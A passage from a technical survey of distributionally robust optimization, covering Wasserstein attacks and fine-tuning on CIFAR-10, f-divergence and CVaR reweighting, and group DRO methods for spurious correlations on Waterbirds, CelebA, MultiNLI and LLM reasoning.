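W₂ accuracy rose for all five networks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Pointwise accuracy rose for the first two, which were originally trained only on CIFAR-10 images, and fell for the other three, which were also trained on large external or synthetic datasets. Fine-tuning used only CIFAR-10 images in every case, so these three networks may have lost some of what they had learned from the extra data.

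These are the best results from several configurations per network. Retraining only the last layer of the TRADES network lowered its W₂ accuracy in all four settings tried, while retraining all its layers raised it in all four. For the Gowal network, only one of eight configurations beat the original. The experiments also lack a control that continues ordinary pointwise TRADES for the same 20 epochs. Pointwise accuracy also rose for the first two networks, so some of their W₂ gain may come simply from training longer.

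### When cross-entropy ranks models wrongly

The failure of cross-entropy as an attack loss raises the question of whether any surrogate loss can stand in for the error rate. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that, if the ranking has to be right in every case, none can. Suppose a loss must order any two classifiers by worst-case loss exactly as worst-case error orders them, for every dataset and every positive radius. Then it must have the form

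loss = b_y + a × (1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right), with a > 0

where b_y may depend on the label y but not on the prediction. The result holds for every order p from 1 to infinity, and even without an adversary.

For example, take a problem with two classes and a data point from the first class, and let a classifier give every input a score of t for the first class and 0 for the second. For any t above 0, it always predicts the first class, so no attack that preserves labels can cause an error. But its cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−t)), which is 0.644 for t = 0.1 and 0.007 for t = 5. These two classifiers have the same robust error but different losses, which contradicts the formula above.

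A second theorem shows how wrong the order can be. For cross-entropy and many other common losses, at any radius, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one has no robust error, the other has a robust error as close to 100% as one likes, and the second has the lower worst-case loss. To see this for W₂, put the whole dataset at 0 on the number line. The hesitant classifier gives scores of 0.1 and 0 everywhere. The confident one gives 5 and 0 everywhere except at the single point 1.054ε, where the scores tie, which Le and colleagues count as an error. The budget is just enough to move 90% of the mass to that point:

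| Classifier | Worst-case error | Worst-case cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0% | 0.644 |
| Confident | 90% | 0.1 × 0.007 + 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.625 |

Neither classifier resembles a trained network. A continuous network can't change its scores at only one point, and training would quickly raise the hesitant classifier's scores, reducing its loss to almost zero. The theorem concerns the ranking of arbitrary pairs of classifiers, so it does not imply that minimizing worst-case cross-entropy produces a fragile model.

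Le and colleagues also look for such reversals among trained CIFAR-10 networks, comparing a ResNet-18 with eight others. On the full test set, they report that one of the eight has both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18, for p = 1, 2 and ∞. To imitate the second theorem, they pick a single image for each pair of networks, so that one network misclassifies it and the other classifies it correctly at every attacked point they tried, yet has the higher loss. The robust errors are then 100% and 0%, but only on one image chosen to produce this result. The full-test-set comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that reversals happen between real networks, though not that they are common or large. Bai and colleagues' results matter more for anyone testing a network, because replacing the attack loss changed the measured accuracy by 16 points.

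### Finding errors first, then allocating mass

Le and colleagues propose an attack that uses gradients only to find errors, and then maximizes the error rate directly. The first stage starts from each correctly classified image and follows a separate path towards each of the highest-scoring wrong classes (three on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet). Each path takes up to 16 steps of length ε/4. When a path first reaches an error, the algorithm repeatedly halves the last step to locate the boundary more precisely, and it keeps the closest error from any path.

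The second stage computes how much of each image's mass to move to the errors found. For the error rate, this is the knapsack problem from the section on shared budgets, with estimated distances instead of exact ones, and a linear program solves it. The gradient attack wastes budget by moving many images only part of the way to an error.

Other attacks can supply the candidate points for the second stage, which helps to separate the two improvements. The table shows accuracy for one adversarially trained ResNet-18 on each dataset, with a pixel radius of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet:

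| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 65.5% | 52.9% |
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 55.5% | 27.7% | 25.3% |
| W₂, gradient attack alone | 46.7% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| W₂, gradient attack, then allocation | 31.4% | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| W₂, error search, then allocation | 25.2% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| W₁, error search, then allocation | 12.9% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Allocation accounts for more than half of the improvement over the gradient attack on each dataset, although extra candidate points, some of them from an attack at four times the radius, also contribute to the result in the fourth row. Under W₁, candidates from the gradient attack reduced accuracy to zero on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For p = ∞ there is no budget to allocate, and AutoAttack remained stronger than the new search on all three networks.

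On CIFAR-10, the W₂ attack turned 59.4% of the images into errors, so the budget limits the root mean square of their moves to 1.3ε, or about 10/255. AutoAttack, which can move every image by up to 8/255, left more than twice as many images correctly classified than the W₂ attack did. This network's robustness therefore falls quickly just beyond the usual test radius.

Le and colleagues ran the W₂ attack on 18 networks. Average accuracy was 29.5% on CIFAR-10, 9.1% on CIFAR-100 and 17.7% on ImageNet, which is 4 to 7 points lower than with candidates from the best of the four other attacks compared. The CIFAR-10 average includes one network without adversarial training, which scored zero. On the other nine CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 12 to 25 points lower under the W₂ attack than under the gradient attack alone. The gains from fine-tuning are smaller, between 1 and 10 points, and were measured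 with the gradient attack, so those tests would be worth repeating with the stronger W₂ attack.

A stronger attack can also change which network looks better. Under the gradient attack, the larger Wang 2023 network has a W₂ accuracy of 55.6%, and a network by Xu and colleagues has 52.4%. Under the new attack, the Wang network falls to 38.3% and the Xu network to 40.8%. Some of the differences in the earlier table of RobustBench networks may therefore reflect how well the gradient attack works on each network rather than how robust the network is.

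The new figures are still upper bounds on true robust accuracy, because a better search might find closer errors and so fit more of them within the attack's limit. The paths in the first stage follow local gradients, so they can miss the nearest error, and they never go farther than 4ε from the original image. Lower bounds would require a certificate, which neither Le and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues provide for these networks.

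## F-divergence balls, which reweight examples without moving them

The adversaries so far have all moved inputs, whereas an f-divergence adversary only changes the weights of the training examples. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i, and let wᵢ be the factor by which the adversary multiplies that example's probability of 1/n. The adversary's problem is

maximize (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ  subject to  wᵢ ≥ 0, (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and (1/n) Σᵢ f(wᵢ) ≤ r

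where r is the radius of the ball. The adversary needs only the n losses, so there is no search through the space of inputs.

### The worst-case weights

High losses gain weight and low ones lose it, in a way that depends on f:

- Kullback-Leibler: wᵢ is proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ), where a larger radius means a smaller λ.
- Chi-square, with f(w) = (w − 1)²: wᵢ is proportional to ℓᵢ − η if the loss is above a threshold η, and zero otherwise.
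- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): a cap of 1/α on every weight replaces the limit on divergence. The adversary gives the cap to the highest losses until it has used up the total weight, so the result is the average of the worst fraction α of the losses.

Here are the weights for four examples with losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5:

| Loss | Kullback-Leibler (λ = 2, r = 0.46) | Chi-square (r = 1) | CVaR (α = 0.4) |
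|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.63 | 2.5 |

All three adversaries raise the average loss from 2 to about 3.9. The chi-square threshold is 0.26, so the example with zero loss gets zero weight.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the last two as members of one family, in which only losses above a threshold count:

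CVaR:  min over η of { η + (1/α) × mean of (ℓ − η)₊ }

chi-square:  min over η of { η + √(1 + r) × root mean square of (ℓ − η)₊ }

where (·)₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. Either way, the search over distributions becomes a minimization over one extra number. They also prove that protection against more extreme reweightings requires more data. If f(w) grows like w^k, the fitted model's excess worst-case loss shrinks roughly like 1/√n when k is 2 or more, but only like n^(−1/3) when k = 1.5, and no method can improve on these rates in general.

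The weights depend on all n losses, but large models train on small batches. Levy, Carmon and colleagues instead compute the worst-case weights within each batch (*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2020). On average this underestimates the worst case. With α = 0.01, for example, about 90% of batches of ten contain none of the worst 1% of examples. For CVaR and batches of size b, they prove that the underestimate is at most of order 1/√(αb). In their experiments with linear models on digits and ImageNet, the underestimate became negligible with batches as small as 10. The batch methods also needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that use the full dataset.

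### The link to variance

For small chi-square balls, the worst case has a simple form. Write wᵢ = 1 + uᵢ, so that the uᵢ average to zero and their mean square is at most r. The adversary then adds the average of uᵢ(ℓᵢ − mean loss) to the ordinary loss. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √r times the standard deviation of the losses, and the adversary reaches the bound by choosing uᵢ proportional to ℓᵢ − mean loss. Therefore

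worst-case loss = mean loss + √(r × variance of the losses)

as long as this choice makes no weight negative. In the example above, the variance is 3.5, so a radius of 0.25 gives 2 + 0.94 = 2.94. At r = 1 the formula would give the first example a weight of −0.07, so the true worst case is slightly below the formula's value.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use an f-divergence ball to correct for small samples. The sample average is a less reliable estimate of the expected loss when losses vary widely, so it makes sense to penalize the variation. Adding the standard deviation to the loss directly usually gives a nonconvex problem, whereas the DRO objective is convex whenever the loss is. Their radius is 2ρ/n (in the convention used here), where the constant ρ sets the confidence level, so the ball shrinks as data accumulate. A ball meant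 to protect against a change in the population must keep a fixed radius, because more data from the old population do not make the change smaller.

### Protecting minorities without labels

One reason to fix the radius is that a dataset may contain groups that nobody has labeled. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto et al. (2018) consider a service that retrains on data from its own users. A minority with a high loss contributes little to the average, so ordinary training does little to reduce that group's loss. Some of the group's members then leave, so the next training set contains fewer examples from the group and its loss rises again.

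DRO can bound the loss of every group above a given size without knowing who belongs to it. If a group makes up a share α of the population, reweighting the population to match that group multiplies each example's probability by at most 1/α. These weights average 1, so their mean square is at most 1/α, and the group's distribution lies within a chi-square radius of 1/α − 1. The worst-case loss over a ball of that radius is therefore at least the group's loss. Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of (1/α − 1)², which for a 10% minority is 81 instead of 9. The larger radius still covers the group but gives a looser bound. In training they tune the threshold η, so the choice of radius matters more for the bound than for the model.

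In a simplified version of one of their examples, 90% of the data is at −1, 10% is at 1, and the loss is the distance from a data point to the chosen number θ. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which gives θ = −1 and leaves the minority with a loss of 2. With r = 9, the adversary can put all the weight on either group, so the worst-case loss is smallest at θ = 0, where both groups have a loss of 1.

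Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 crowdworkers to retype tweets in one of the dialects, rate the system, and say whether they would keep using it. They then used the answers to simulate repeated retraining. With chi-square DRO, the minority's median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while the majority did slightly worse. The retention figures come from a survey question and a simulation, so nobody observed users leaving.

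### What reweighting cannot do

Reweighting examples does not help against adversarial examples. In the four-point dataset, the classifier that outputs "positive" above 0 gets all four examples right. Its error on each example is 0, so any weighted average of the errors is also 0, and the worst-case error is 0 for every f and every radius. Yet moving the point at 0.2 left by slightly more than 0.2 makes the classifier get it wrong.

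With a surrogate loss, reweighting at least picks out the vulnerable example. Under the logistic loss, with x as the score, the point at 0.2 has a loss of 0.60 and the point at 3.0 has a loss of 0.05, so the adversary shifts weight to the point at 0.2. But even with all the weight there, the loss is only 0.60, while moving the point to −1 would raise it to 1.31. Training on the reweighted data may push the decision boundary away from the point, but the objective doesn't guarantee a particular margin.

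### The error rate under reweighting

Now suppose the classifier does make mistakes, with an ordinary error of e. The losses are zeros and ones with mean e and variance e(1 − e), so the variance formula gives

worst-case error = e + √(r e (1 − e)) for e ≤ 1/(1 + r)

and 1 for larger e, because the adversary can then put all the weight on misclassified examples. For e = 0.05 and r = 1, the worst-case error is about 0.27. The adversary multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by 5.4 and that of each correct one by 0.77. For CVaR, the worst-case error is e/α, up to a maximum of 1.

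| Ordinary error | Chi-square, r = 1 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 10% |
| 5% | 27% | 50% |
| 10% | 40% | 100% |
| 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

Both columns rise with the ordinary error until they reach 100%. A classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, so it is optimal under DRO too. Hu, Niu and colleagues prove this for every f-divergence in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018). In any reweighting, the weights of the misclassified examples can be replaced by their average, and likewise for the correctly classified ones. This leaves the weighted error unchanged and, because f is convex, doesn't increase the divergence. The adversary therefore needs only two weights, and their worst-case values depend on the classifier only through e.

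The same formula shows how loose the bound for unlabeled minorities can be. At r = 9, a classifier with an ordinary error of 5% has a worst-case error of 70%, although no group that makes up 10% of the data can have an error above 50%. The worst group is the set of misclassified examples, which rarely matches a group of people anyone had in mind. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this looseness and consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans.

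### Why a surrogate loss does not rescue it

Training uses a surrogate loss, which takes more than two values, so the argument about the error rate doesn't apply directly. Hu and colleagues show that DRO with a standard surrogate such as cross-entropy still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier, provided the learner knows the true distribution and can choose any measurable classifier.

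The other result covers finite data and any model with a single output score, including neural networks. If DRO training settles at a solution, ordinary training with some steeper loss could settle there too. The steeper loss multiplies the slope of the original by a factor that grows with the loss, as the adversary's weights do. For example, with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, and Kullback-Leibler weights with λ = 1, the weight is proportional to 1 + e^(−m), and the steeper loss is the exponential loss e^(−m), apart from constants. Boosting algorithms have used the exponential loss for decades, but it is rarely considered a defense against distribution shift, and it is more sensitive to mislabeled examples than the logistic loss.

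### When the argument fails

With a restricted model, a steeper surrogate can lead to a different and sometimes better classifier. In their 2016 paper, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers to predict whether an HIV-1 enzyme cuts a given protein, limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values. About a fifth of the examples were positive. With the largest ball they report in detail, test error fell from 18.8% to 14.7% on the positive class and rose from 3.2% to 3.3% on the negative class. Overall error fell from 6.4% to 5.7%, even though the average logistic loss rose from 0.17 to 0.30. This is consistent with the theorem about the error rate, since the steeper loss seems to have approximated the error rate better here. The ball's radius was about 3.4, which is far too large to be only a correction for sampling error.

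Regression is another exception, because the loss used to train the model is usually also the one used to evaluate it. Regression losses can take many values, and two models with the same average loss can have very different worst cases. This is why DRO gives a different answer in the example with data at −1 and 1.

Randomized classifiers also avoid this limitation. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of five classifiers that are each right on 90% of the data, with no two wrong on the same example. Each has a CVaR error of 1 at α = 0.1. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction lowers this to 0.2, since no example has an expected error above one fifth. The average error is still 10%, but it is spread over half of the data instead of a tenth. Zhai and colleagues build such ensembles by boosting. They train each new classifier with more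 weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, then use a linear program to set the probability of using each classifier. On four benchmark datasets, the ensembles had better tail performance than deterministic models.

### Restricting the reweighting to categories

Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. Their remedy is a structured uncertainty set. The user divides the data into categories, such as classes or the places where the data come from, and the adversary can change only the weight of each category as a whole. With a small chi-square radius,

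worst-case error = overall error + √r × standard deviation of the category errors

Suppose there are two equally common categories and r = 0.25:

| Classifier | Category errors | Overall error | Worst case, free weights | Worst case, category weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% and 20% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Second | 11% and 11% | 11% | 27% | 11% |

The first classifier ranks higher under free reweighting, as it does under ordinary error, but the second ranks higher under category reweighting. The next section covers group DRO, which develops category reweighting further.

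In experiments with linear models on eight datasets, Hu and colleagues used classes as categories and a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.5. On a census dataset for predicting income, both ordinary training and DRO with free weights had a worst-case error of 30.4% over changes in class proportions. Category weights reduced it to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Free weights didn't achieve a lower ordinary error than ordinary training on any dataset. Category weights had the lowest worst-case error on seven datasets and were within 0.1 points of the lowest on the eighth.

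### Moving and reweighting together

Birrell and Ebrahimi let the adversary both move and reweight examples, using an optimal-transport-regularized divergence:

D^c(Q‖P) = inf over M of { D(M‖P) + C(M, Q) }

The adversary first reweights P into an intermediate distribution M and then transports M onto Q. The f-divergence D measures the first step, and the transport cost C measures the second. The ball is almost a pure f-divergence ball when transport is penalized much more heavily than reweighting, and almost a pure transport ball when it is penalized much less.

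With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the training problem becomes

minimize over θ and γ > 0:  γr + γ log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp( φ_γ(θ; zᵢ)/γ ) )

where φ_γ is the robust surrogate of Sinha and colleagues, the highest value of the loss minus γ times the transport cost. The adversary moves an example if some move raises its loss by more than the penalty, and then weights it in proportion to exp(φ_γ/γ). The weight therefore depends on how bad the example can become, rather than on its clean loss. An example that the model classifies confidently, and that no affordable move can harm, loses weight. With some other divergences, examples below a threshold drop out completely, though they can return later because the threshold changes during training.

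On the four-point dataset, reweighting alone gave an error of 0, and moving each point by up to 0.5 gave the adversarial error of 0.25 found earlier. Combining these moves with reweighting within a chi-square radius of 1 raises the error to 0.25 + √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.68.

Hu and colleagues' argument also applies to this hard limit. If the loss is the error rate, the combined worst case depends only on the adversarial error and rises with it, so reweighting doesn't change which classifier is best. Any benefit must come from the surrogate loss or the training process.

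Birrell and Ebrahimi added reweighting to three adversarial training methods and attacked the networks at the same radii that Bui and colleagues used. Each cell shows percent accuracy without reweighting, then with it.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, graded cost | 81.7 → 80.3 | 48.4 → 48.6 | 73.5 → 70.5 | 41.9 → 43.8 |
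| TRADES, hard limit | 80.8 → 80.8 | 49.1 → 51.8 | 68.1 → 67.1 | 46.7 → 49.9 |
| MART, hard limit | 81.9 → 81.0 | 48.2 → 50.6 | 68.1 → 65.5 | 44.8 → 50.2 |

Accuracy under AutoAttack was higher with reweighting in all six comparisons, but in five of them the figures without reweighting come from the paper by Bui and colleagues. In the sixth, PGD training with the graded cost on CIFAR-10, Birrell and Ebrahimi reran the baseline themselves, and reweighting gained only 0.2 points under attack and lost 1.4 on clean images. Their rerun differed from the original figure by 3.6 points, which is more than the gain in four of the other five comparisons. The evidence that reweighting helps is therefore weak until someone trains both versions with the same code and several random seeds.

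The theory has moved further. Birrell and Ebrahimi showed how to compute the worst case on a sample, and Birrell and Shen bound how far the lowest worst-case loss on the sample can be from the lowest for the population. For transport alone, the probability that the two differ by more than 2Dₙ + t, in a given direction, is at most

exp(−2nt²/β²)

where β is the largest possible loss and Dₙ measures the complexity of the set of models. With 50,000 examples, β = 5 and t = 0.05, this is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. Earlier guarantees covered only Wasserstein distances, while this one also covers hard limits and a class of graded costs. It requires a loss whose slope in the input is bounded.

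When the adversary also reweights, the guarantee covers only classification, and the bound has one extra term per class, each of which shrinks as the sample grows. To handle TRADES and MART, Birrell and Shen treat the clean input as part of the label. The reweighted theorem applies only to a finite set of labels, so it apparently doesn't cover the reweighted forms of TRADES and MART in the table. For deep networks, Dₙ is likely to be the largest term in the bound, as the complexity term was in the certificate of Sinha and colleagues.

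## Group DRO and worst-group accuracy

Hu and colleagues limited how far an adversary could change the weights of whole categories. Group DRO removes that limit. The user divides the training data into groups, and the adversary may mix them in any proportions. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g, the objective is

minimize over θ:  max { Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) : q_g ≥ 0, Σ_g q_g = 1 }  =  max over g of L_g(θ)

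The two maxima are equal because a weighted average of the group losses can't exceed the largest loss, and the adversary can reach that maximum by putting all the weight on the group with the largest loss. The objective therefore doesn't depend on how common each group is. The corresponding test metric is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to test group DRO. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right but misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. The misleading link between bird type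 and background is an example of a spurious correlation.

The table shows an ordinarily trained network's test accuracy on each of the four groups, as measured in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |

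Weighted by the group sizes in training, the average accuracy is 97.3%, which hides the failure on the small groups.

### The online algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would take a pass through the whole dataset at every step. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight q_g for each group. Each training step does the following:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example from it.
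2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × the loss on that example), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on θ to reduce the loss on the example, with the length of the step multiplied by q_g.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 2, and η = 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, ten visits to each group would change the weights to 0.14 and 0.86. In practice, the larger steps on the second group reduce its loss, and its weight shrinks again if its loss falls below the first group's.

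An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the gap between their method's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks like 1/√T over T steps. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer with their method than with ordinary training.

### Results with and without strong regularization

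Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men, so gender is a misleading cue. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the network must tell whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions, so they are a misleading cue. In each dataset, a group is one combination of label and misleading cue.

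The table shows test accuracy in percent, first the average and then the worst group.

| Regularization | Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3, 60.0 | 97.4, 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8, 41.1 | 94.7, 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5, 65.7 | 82.0, 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7, 21.3 | 96.6, 84.6 |
| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 95.8, 37.8 | 93.5, 86.7 |
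| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8, 6.7 | 93.2, 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6, 25.0 | 91.8, 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8, 66.0 | 81.4, 77.7 |

With standard regularization, the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly. A group's weight only multiplies its gradient, so it has little effect once the loss is close to zero. The weights also stop moving apart. With losses of 0.001 and 0.002 in the earlier example, ten visits to each group would leave both weights at 0.500. A network with zero loss on every training example minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss, even if it has only memorized the 56 waterbirds on land. Group DRO still gained 17 points on Waterbirds, presumably because the weights mattered before the network fit all the training examples.

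Strong regularization prevents the network from classifying every training example correctly. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on squared weights to 10,000 times its usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Under this penalty, ordinary training fit the small groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training set fell to 35.7%. Group DRO kept it at 97.5%. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties didn't help, but stopping after three passes through the data did.

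Small groups still generalize worse than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This adjustment, used with the strong penalty, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

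Group DRO can help even when the groups aren't exactly right. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they trained with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

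Differentially private training can also cancel the effect of group weights. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length so that no single person's data has much influence on the model. If a small group's weight lengthens its gradients, clipping may shorten them again. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) instead draw more examples from high-weight groups and adjust each group's clipping limit to keep the privacy guarantee. They report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods.

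### Balancing the groups

A simpler remedy is to show the network every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues found this somewhat worse than group DRO on the two image datasets (88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds, and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA) and much worse on MultiNLI (64.8% against 77.7%). They also prove that for convex losses, the group DRO solution is a minimizer of the average loss under some fixed weighting of the data, but such a weighting may not exist for nonconvex losses.

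Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison with more tuning. They tried 50 random settings for each method, ran each setting five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. They also added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

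| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Groups sampled equally often | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Large groups cut to the smallest | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, against 63.7% in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. Much of group DRO's original advantage on this dataset therefore seems to come from how well each study tuned its baseline. Cutting the groups to equal size leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, but it gave the highest accuracy on that dataset, and training was about seven times faster than with group DRO. On the image datasets and CivilComments, the differences between group DRO and the balancing methods are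 mostly within the variation between runs.

Group DRO's strongest result is on MultiNLI, where it beat every other method by at least 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing the groups is too drastic for this dataset. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain the negation words, so a model can't use them as a cue on most of the data. Cutting the groups to equal size also discards about 96% of the examples, whereas group DRO can give a group extra weight without discarding the rest.

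Group labels mattered most for choosing the settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 points for the equal-size method, averaged over the four datasets.

### Just Train Twice

Labeling the group of every training example is expensive. Just Train Twice needs group labels only for a validation set. It trains an ordinary network briefly and collects the training examples that this network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on data in which those examples appear many times. On the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the collected set, which contained 87.5% of them.

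Liu and colleagues reported that their method reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO. Over four datasets, it closed three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. When Idrissi and colleagues ran the method, however, it clearly beat ordinary training only on CivilComments, because better tuning of the baseline again removed most of the gain.

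CVaR, which also needs no group labels in training, reached a worst-group accuracy of only 75.9% on Waterbirds. It recomputes the worst examples at every step, while Just Train Twice selects them once. Liu and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by updating the Just Train Twice examples during training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated them every 50 passes through the data and 77.1% when they did so every 10. Just Train Twice depends on group labels for tuning. When they tuned it for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

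### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognize the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by replacing the backgrounds of test images with plain gray. An ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on gray backgrounds. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 94% on the gray images, up from 38.4% on the originals.

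They therefore keep the ordinary network and retrain only its last layer, which turns the learned features into a prediction, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This retraining is just logistic regression. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracy with the group DRO results they cite.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
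| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set and uses the validation set only for tuning, while last-layer retraining also fits the model on the validation set. Last-layer retraining is clearly the better choice when few group labels are available, but group DRO scores three points higher on MultiNLI.

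Retraining the last layer can't recover features that the network has discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this happened when CIFAR-10 photographs were paired with a very simple cue that predicted the label perfectly. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, instead retrain a classifier on features from all the layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

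### Groups in language-model training

For language models, the groups can be texts that mention the same subject. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) fine-tune BERT models with several forms of DRO, including one that groups sentences by the demographic category they mention, such as gender or religion. Their own variant infers the groups with a second network, and they report much less social bias with little loss in performance.

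Reasoning models need a different grouping, because the problems that are hard for them change during training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by the model's recent success on them. The method builds on GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training makes those that score above the problem's average more likely. Panaganti and colleagues record how often at least one of eight answers is correct and sort the problems into bins by this rate, from 0–10% upward. They multiply each bin's contribution to each update by a weight, exp(ηS), where S is a running average of the bin's loss.

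If the weights followed the loss in each batch, a few noisy batches could concentrate them on one or two bins. Several features prevent this:

- The running average smooths out the noise.
- S must stay between −C and C, so no bin's weight can be more than exp(2ηC) times another's.
- S uses the average loss per problem, so a bin doesn't gain weight just by containing many problems.
- A problem changes bins only when its success rate crosses a boundary by some margin.

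The method also has a version of the weights that reserves a small equal share for every bin. But the updates use the weights without this share, so in practice the limits on S keep each bin's weight from getting too small.

In a toy study on the MATH benchmark, the model solved 33.9% of problems in the worst group on the first try with GRPO, 37.7% with an earlier form of group DRO and 39.6% with the new weights. Two thirds of the total improvement over GRPO came from group DRO, and the rest from the new weighting. The earlier form concentrated on about 12 groups, while the new one kept about 24 active, so the toy study must have divided the problems more finely than the ten bins described above.

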